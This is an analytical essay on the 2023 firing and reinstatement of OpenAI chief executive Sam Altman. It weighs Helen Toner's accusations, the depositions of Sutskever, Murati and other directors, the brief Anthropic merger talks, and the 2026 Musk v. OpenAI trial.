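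A scandal that month gave the second explanation some support. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) recounted that departing employees had signed agreements under which they could lose their vested equity if they criticised OpenAI. Altman said he had not known about the clause and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. The agreements help explain why former employees kept quiet, but they do not show that employees signed the staff letter out of fear. Most of those who signed had simpler reasons, including the share sale and the wish to keep working together. One former employee, Geoffrey Irving, did speak up under his own name. He had worked for Altman for two years, and wrote that Altman had always been nice to him but had "lied to me on various occasions".

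### Y Combinator and Loopt

Toner then mistakenly said that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had fired him and that the matter "was hushed up at the time". She offered this as a sign that the trouble at OpenAI was not new.

Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, publicly denied that it had fired Altman. He wrote that Altman had run both Y Combinator and OpenAI for several years. When OpenAI announced a for-profit arm with Altman as chief executive, Graham's co-founder Jessica Livingston told Altman that if he was going to work full-time at OpenAI, Y Combinator should find someone else to run it, and he agreed. Graham said they would have been equally happy for Altman to give up OpenAI instead: "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other."

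The Washington Post had reported in November 2023, citing anonymous sources, that Y Combinator had asked Altman to leave, so Toner did not invent the story. But Graham had told The Wall Street Journal in December that it would be wrong to use the word "fired", and a quick search would have found that. Telling someone to choose between two jobs arguably pushes them out of the one they give up, but listeners would have taken Toner to mean something much worse, that Altman was fired for dishonesty and the firing was hushed up.

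She was more careful about Loopt, Altman's first startup, saying that its managers had "apparently" asked the board twice to fire him over "deceptive and chaotic behavior". This claim also came from The Wall Street Journal, which relied on unnamed people describing events more than ten years old. Loopt's board kept Altman until the company was sold in 2012. Neither story added much to Toner's case, which was based on what she had seen at OpenAI, and the first gave her critics an easy reason to doubt the rest.

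### What she added under oath

Toner argued more broadly that no single incident explained the firing. She said Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation", but after years of this the four directors could no longer believe him. Outsiders can't easily test this argument, because each example looks small by itself and they have to trust her about how the examples add up.

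Her deposition gave some of the details, including disputes about who should sit on the board. In April 2023 Altman emailed the directors to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he should probably step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, offered a product called Poe that gave users access to several firms' language models. Toner testified that the board had already discussed such conflicts and had agreed to rule out only people closely involved with companies training advanced models to compete with OpenAI's, which Quora was not doing. When she objected, Brockman said instead that D'Angelo was causing confusion inside the company by being both a customer and a director. Altman agreed to try to sort this out with D'Angelo first. Toner said she later learned that he had never really tried, and she came to think that he and Brockman were "searching for an excuse"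 to remove a director who had become more active.

She also described Altman's plan to give several hundred thousand dollars to a political campaign by Will Hurd, who had left the board and was expected to return. Altman dropped the idea after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected. Meanwhile, the board could not agree on new members. The candidates included four AI safety researchers, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner said Altman generally proposed people with commercial startup experience, and she agreed that he had been stalling.

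This last dispute may have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI was becoming a very large business and its chief executive could reasonably want directors who had run one. The staff letter would soon accuse the existing board of incompetence. The D'Angelo episode is harder to excuse if Toner has described it accurately, because it suggests that Altman had tried to remove one independent director six months before he turned against another. If he had succeeded, there would not have been four votes to fire him.

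### The exchange in The Economist

A few days before the podcast came out, Toner and McCauley published an article in The Economist that used the firing to argue that governments had to regulate AI companies. They wrote that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI, which was set up to do that. They had concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

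The events of November 2023 partly support them. OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but within five days, employees with shares to sell and an investor with billions at stake had helped to reverse the decision. However, WilmerHale criticized the old board's haste, which suggests that a better-prepared dismissal might have held. One failure at one company can't show whether commercial pressure or poor preparation explains the reversal. The case for outside regulation doesn't depend on Altman's honesty, since an honest chief executive would face the same commercial pressure. McCauley made a similar point at the trial, when she said it was "very suboptimal" for one chief executive to be making decisions that affect the public good.

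The two women also attacked Altman in the article, writing that his "long-standing patterns of behaviour" had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols". They said that senior leaders had told the board of a "toxic culture of lying", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI board member gives her reasons for Sam Altman's short-lived dismissal* (2024). They complained that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify its conclusion about Altman and had not shared the WilmerHale report even with employees. This complaint was reasonable but awkward for them to make, because the staff had said much the same about the old board's statement in November.

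Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine. They wrote that the WilmerHale review had found that safety concerns were not behind the firing, described OpenAI's talks with governments about AI, and said Altman had been forthcoming with them. Their experience is weak evidence of how he had treated the previous board, because a chief executive who has just survived a dismissal for lack of candour has every reason to be open with the new board.

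Marcus objected that Taylor and Summers were attacking a straw man. He wrote that the old board had never claimed to be acting on an immediate safety danger. It had said that Altman was not candid, and Toner's examples on the podcast were about lying, withholding information and misrepresentation. Marcus wrote that Taylor and Summers "didn't address trust at all", although OpenAI's own summary of the review attributed the firing to a loss of trust.

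Marcus is right about the main point. A finding that the board did not fire Altman over product safety does not answer Toner's claim that he misled her. But Marcus went too far when he called the reply close to defamatory. He also argued that Altman's actions must have played some part in the breakdown in trust, because the summary did not blame it on the old board's imagination. They probably did, but the summary doesn't establish that, and trust can break down through misunderstanding.

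Taylor and Summers had some excuse for writing about safety, since Toner and McCauley had mentioned "internal safety protocols" and built their article around the dangers of AI. In later testimony, McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed to the firing. Three of them concerned safety reviews, which makes safety and trust look even harder to separate. WilmerHale's finding is consistent with this testimony only if the directors were troubled by what Altman had told them, or failed to tell them, about the reviews, and not by the models themselves. That distinction is narrow, but it matches what Toner said on the podcast, and the reply from Taylor and Summers does not contradict it.

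## 2025 and 2026: sworn evidence on how the board carried out the firing

Many people who believed what Toner said about Altman still thought the board had bungled his dismissal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sided with the directors in November 2023, but he wrote in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* (2023) that the board had "utterly failed in its communications". He was harsher after Toner's podcast interview, noting in *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* (2024) that the directors had been considering the move for more than a month, yet "they went in with basically no explanation, no plan, and got killed."

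The evidence on how this happened came mostly from Musk's lawsuit, in the depositions of Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Murati.

### Secrecy before the firing and silence after it

Toner said on the podcast that the directors expected Altman to fight them if he got any hint of their plans, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. Sutskever testified that he sent his memo only to the independent directors because, if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He used a disappearing email because he worried that the memo might leak.

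They had good grounds for this fear, because Altman had recently tried to remove one of the four and they needed every vote. Piedmont Exedra, a Californian local news site, reported McCauley's testimony that after the firing the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Altman was more conciliatory in private texts to Murati that weekend, asking what would make things better and telling her he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps".

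Secrecy also meant that the directors never heard Altman's side. Readers discussing Mowshowitz's 2023 post suggested that the four could have called a full board meeting, put their concerns to him and listened to his answer before voting. One reader guessed that they avoided this because he might have changed a director's mind. He might well have, given that Sutskever changed sides within three days, but that possibility was a reason to hear him.

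The need for secrecy explains why the directors gave Microsoft and the staff no warning, but it ended when they told Altman he was fired, so it doesn't explain why they said so little afterward. According to Field, the four had signed the document dismissing him on 16 November, the day before they announced it. They had also had weeks to draft a fuller statement. Mowshowitz thought they should have asked the executives who had complained about Altman to put their complaints on the record. In a second statement on Sunday, the board said Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined its supervision of the company, but again gave no example. Shear had written that he checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, but according to Mowshowitz, even he could not get a full explanation and threatened to leave if he didn't get one.

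In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal published an investigation by Keach Hagey, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12* (2025) discusses. According to Hagey, the directors held back some of the evidence because they were counting on Murati's support and felt unable to disclose that much of their information had come from her. Mowshowitz had earlier suggested that the board held back because it had no single shocking incident to point to. He argued that people who hear ten examples of misconduct often judge the case by the weakest one.

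Neither reason justifies giving no examples. The directors had learned through D'Angelo that Altman owned the Startup Fund, so they could have mentioned that without exposing Murati. It would not have satisfied everyone, but it would have given employees a specific example to consider. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, thought that the directors had meant well and that their decision was wrong but not unreasonable. He argued that once they had made it, they owed everyone with a stake in the company a clear and convincing explanation. This criticism is fairer than most because it applies even if Altman deserved to be fired.

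### The Sutskever memo

Sutskever wrote his memo because the independent directors asked him for evidence. He testified that after he told them his concerns, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. On the first page of the 52-page memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. When asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered "Termination." He also wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman.

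Most, and possibly all, of the screenshots came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo asking Sutskever how he had checked its claims, and he usually had not. His claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour came from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever had not asked Lightcap about it. Murati was also his only source for the claim that Stripe, the payments company, had "essentially fired" Brockman. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon either, the executive whose legal opinion Altman had allegedly misrepresented in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo's safety review.

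In the memo, Sutskever had suggested several people the directors might want to talk to, but he could not recall any discussion with the other directors about doing so. When Eddy asked why he had not approached these people himself, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had "fully believed" Murati and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

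A board should check evidence like this before dismissing a chief executive, although some of it has held up. Hagey reported that OpenAI's top lawyer denied giving the opinion Altman attributed to him, and Murati later testified that Altman had not told her the truth about it. The Y Combinator story has held up less well. Toner repeated a version of it on the podcast in 2024, and Paul Graham denied it. Newspapers had also carried the story, but she had presumably read it in Sutskever's memo too, and calling Graham before the firing could have prevented her mistake.

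Some of the evidence was first-hand. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. According to Hagey's investigation, Altman had promised each man that he could direct OpenAI's research, and Sutskever then began looking to replace Altman. But Sutskever also had a grievance, which gave the other directors another reason to seek an independent view. They could also draw on their own experience with Altman, including the Startup Fund and his attempt to remove Toner.

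Sutskever agreed that the process had been "rushed" and said this was because "the board was inexperienced" in board matters. He was on the board himself and had considered removing Altman for at least a year, waiting until most directors were not "obviously friendly with Sam". That happened after several directors left in quick succession. The directors were short of time only because they feared a leak or another change in the board's membership. An experienced director would probably have told them to hire outside investigators anyway, or at least to prepare for Altman's allies to fight back.

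The four directors also badly misjudged how employees would react. Sutskever testified that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way" about the firing. He was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, so the others had reason to trust his judgment of the staff. This mistake probably did the directors more harm than any unchecked claim in the memo, since the revolt began before most employees knew the memo existed.

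### Murati's part in the firing and its reversal

The four directors made Murati interim chief executive in the document that dismissed Altman, and they needed her to defend the decision to the staff. In testimony that Field reported, Toner said Murati had instead been "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive". Toner said their conversations with Murati had been a significant factor in the decision, but Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team so. She said Murati was waiting to find out how the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". According to Toner, Murati was unwilling to serve as interim chief unless the board could "legitimize" the firing, and did not see that her own support would help to do that.

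Murati's text messages, which became trial exhibits, show her helping Altman while the board was still negotiating. The two exchanged 78 messages in 14 hours from Sunday evening to Monday morning. She told him that Shear was about to replace her and that she hoped Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could "help undo this". Although she had supplied many of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, she was then the first to sign the staff letter, in which employees complained that the board had provided no written evidence.

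Murati had reasons to change sides, or to think that she had never been on the board's side. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", that the board had not been transparent, and that its process could not be trusted. Her complaints about Altman went back to at least September 2022, when she wrote a document, apparently shared with him, about the "chaos and churn" caused by constantly changing priorities. She may have written it in the hope that he would improve. By Hagey's account, the directors did not tell Murati why they had fired Altman when they asked her to take over. They had explained by early Monday, when she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons", but by then they were replacing her with Shear.

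Toner's remark about the wind is a fair criticism of Murati, who let the staff believe there was no evidence when she knew there was. But it is also an admission of the board's poor planning, because if the firing depended on Murati's public support, the directors needed to secure it before they voted or choose an interim chief who would give it. Mowshowitz blamed both sides in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony* (2025), calling the combination of the board's silence and Murati's refusal to back it "fatal". He thought the firing would have succeeded if they had been open about their reasons from the start. That may be too confident, because the share sale and Microsoft's job offers would still have given employees reasons to side with Altman.

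### Toner's share of the blame

The four directors share responsibility for most of these failures. They all signed the dismissal, and any of them could have insisted on a proper inquiry or a better statement, because the other three could not act without a fourth vote. Sutskever was responsible for the unchecked claims in his memo, and Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo for accepting those claims without speaking to the people he had named.

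Eddy's questions implied a more personal criticism, that Toner was too remote from the company. Sutskever believed she had lived in Washington for at least part of her time on the board. He said she attended some board meetings in person, but probably not all, and that he had not dealt with her often in 2023 before their conversations about Altman. He said much the same about McCauley. Independent directors usually have other jobs and see little of the staff, so this is weak evidence of neglect, though it helps explain why the directors did not foresee the revolt.

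Toner made one serious mistake that was hers alone when she said that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. She also defended the board's process in public, and on the podcast she justified its secrecy before the firing much better than its silence afterward.

### The Anthropic merger talks

Sutskever's most damaging testimony about Toner was about a call among the directors the day after the firing, Saturday 18 November, or possibly that Sunday. He said she told the others that there was a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The Information noted that the deal could have put Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in charge of OpenAI. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic was excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and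 that the talks ended almost immediately.

He had been "very unhappy" about the proposal. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and that, as he remembered it, Toner was the most supportive. He could not remember whether anyone had argued for a merger.

Earlier in the deposition Eddy had asked him about Toner's links to Anthropic. She traced the connection from Open Philanthropy through Karnofsky to his wife, Daniela Amodei, and then turned to the October 2023 paper. The order of the questions suggested that Toner had favoured a competitor, though Eddy did not say so.

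After the deposition became public, Toner replied in a social media post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*. "This part is false," she wrote. "I wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen." She also disputed Sutskever's recollection that other directors had supported a merger.

The first part of her denial contradicts Sutskever less than it seems to. Marketing AI Institute reported that he had identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger, but he had testified that he didn't know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. The two do disagree about whether the other directors liked the idea. Mowshowitz found Toner's version highly credible, without explaining why. Sutskever was under oath, but he was recalling a short conversation from two years earlier about a plan he hated, and he could have mistaken a colleague's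 willingness to discuss it for support. Toner had an interest in denying that she had wanted to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, which she had praised. Without a record of the calls, there is no good way to tell whose account is right.

Even if Sutskever is right, the talks are poor evidence that Toner fired Altman to help Anthropic. They took place after the firing, and the practical obstacles that ended them would probably have come up earlier if the directors had planned a merger before the firing. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for a year and opposed the merger, so he at least did not vote to fire Altman to bring one about. The directors could also properly consider the proposal, given the provision in OpenAI's Charter on assisting a safer competitor. But Toner had just published a paper praising Anthropic, and she had a tie to one of its founders through Karnofsky. She would have done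 better to leave the talks to D'Angelo and to say at the time that she was doing so.

Some commentators drew the opposite conclusion from the deposition. Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that the firing now looked like "overwhelmingly an Ilya & Mira led effort", with EA playing a minor role and becoming the scapegoat. The complaints did come mainly from Sutskever and Murati, but Murati has denied wanting Altman fired, and Toner and McCauley cast two of the four votes to fire him.

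### The trial of Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, accusing them of abandoning the company's charitable purpose to make money. According to DW, he wanted both men removed from their posts and about $150 billion in damages paid to an OpenAI nonprofit. His lawyers set out to portray Altman as a liar, which made the directors who had fired him useful witnesses.

The court played Toner's video deposition on 6 May 2026. She said the "pattern of behavior" behind the firing included Altman's dishonesty, his resistance to oversight and his manipulation of the board's processes. Robertson and colleagues reported that she had concluded from the launch of ChatGPT that Altman had little interest in helping the directors oversee the company. That conclusion is easier to defend than an accusation of lying, and it describes a problem that a board could reasonably act on if it persisted.

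Nadella took the stand the following Monday and attacked the board's competence. He had no advance warning of the firing and was pulled out of a meeting to be told about it, according to The Wealth Advisor's *Microsoft CEO says he was never given clarity why Altman was fired*. He asked the directors why they had used the phrase "not consistently candid". The phrase "just didn't sort of suffice" for the chief executive of a company in which Microsoft had invested, he said in testimony quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*, and the directors could have told him about the incidents behind it. He never got "a specific answer", Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI* reported, and he called the affair "amateur city".

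Nadella was not a neutral judge, because Microsoft was a defendant in the case and he had backed Altman throughout the crisis. The directors had a good reason not to warn him before the firing, since he might have told Altman. But that was no reason to refuse him details once Altman knew, and they could hardly run OpenAI without Microsoft's money and computers. Better answers might still not have won him over. He testified, Courthouse News reported, that he had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or going to work for Google or Musk. That gave him a commercial reason to offer them jobs whatever the board told him.

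Altman testified the next day. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, reminded him that a former director had described a "toxic culture of lying" and that seven former OpenAI officials had called him untrustworthy. Molo asked whether he had misled people in business. Altman insisted that he was honest and attributed his trouble with the old board to misunderstandings.

On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims and did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained, and the verdict was only advisory. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, and Musk's lawyer reserved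 the right to appeal, according to DW.

The legality of Altman's dismissal was not one of those claims. Musk's side used the firing as evidence about Altman's character and OpenAI's governance, and even there its relevance was doubtful. Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial live with Field, wrote that McCauley's deposition testimony about profit incentives was "neither here nor there" on whether anyone had made promises to Musk. The verdict therefore does not clear Altman of Toner's accusations or show that the board was wrong to fire him.
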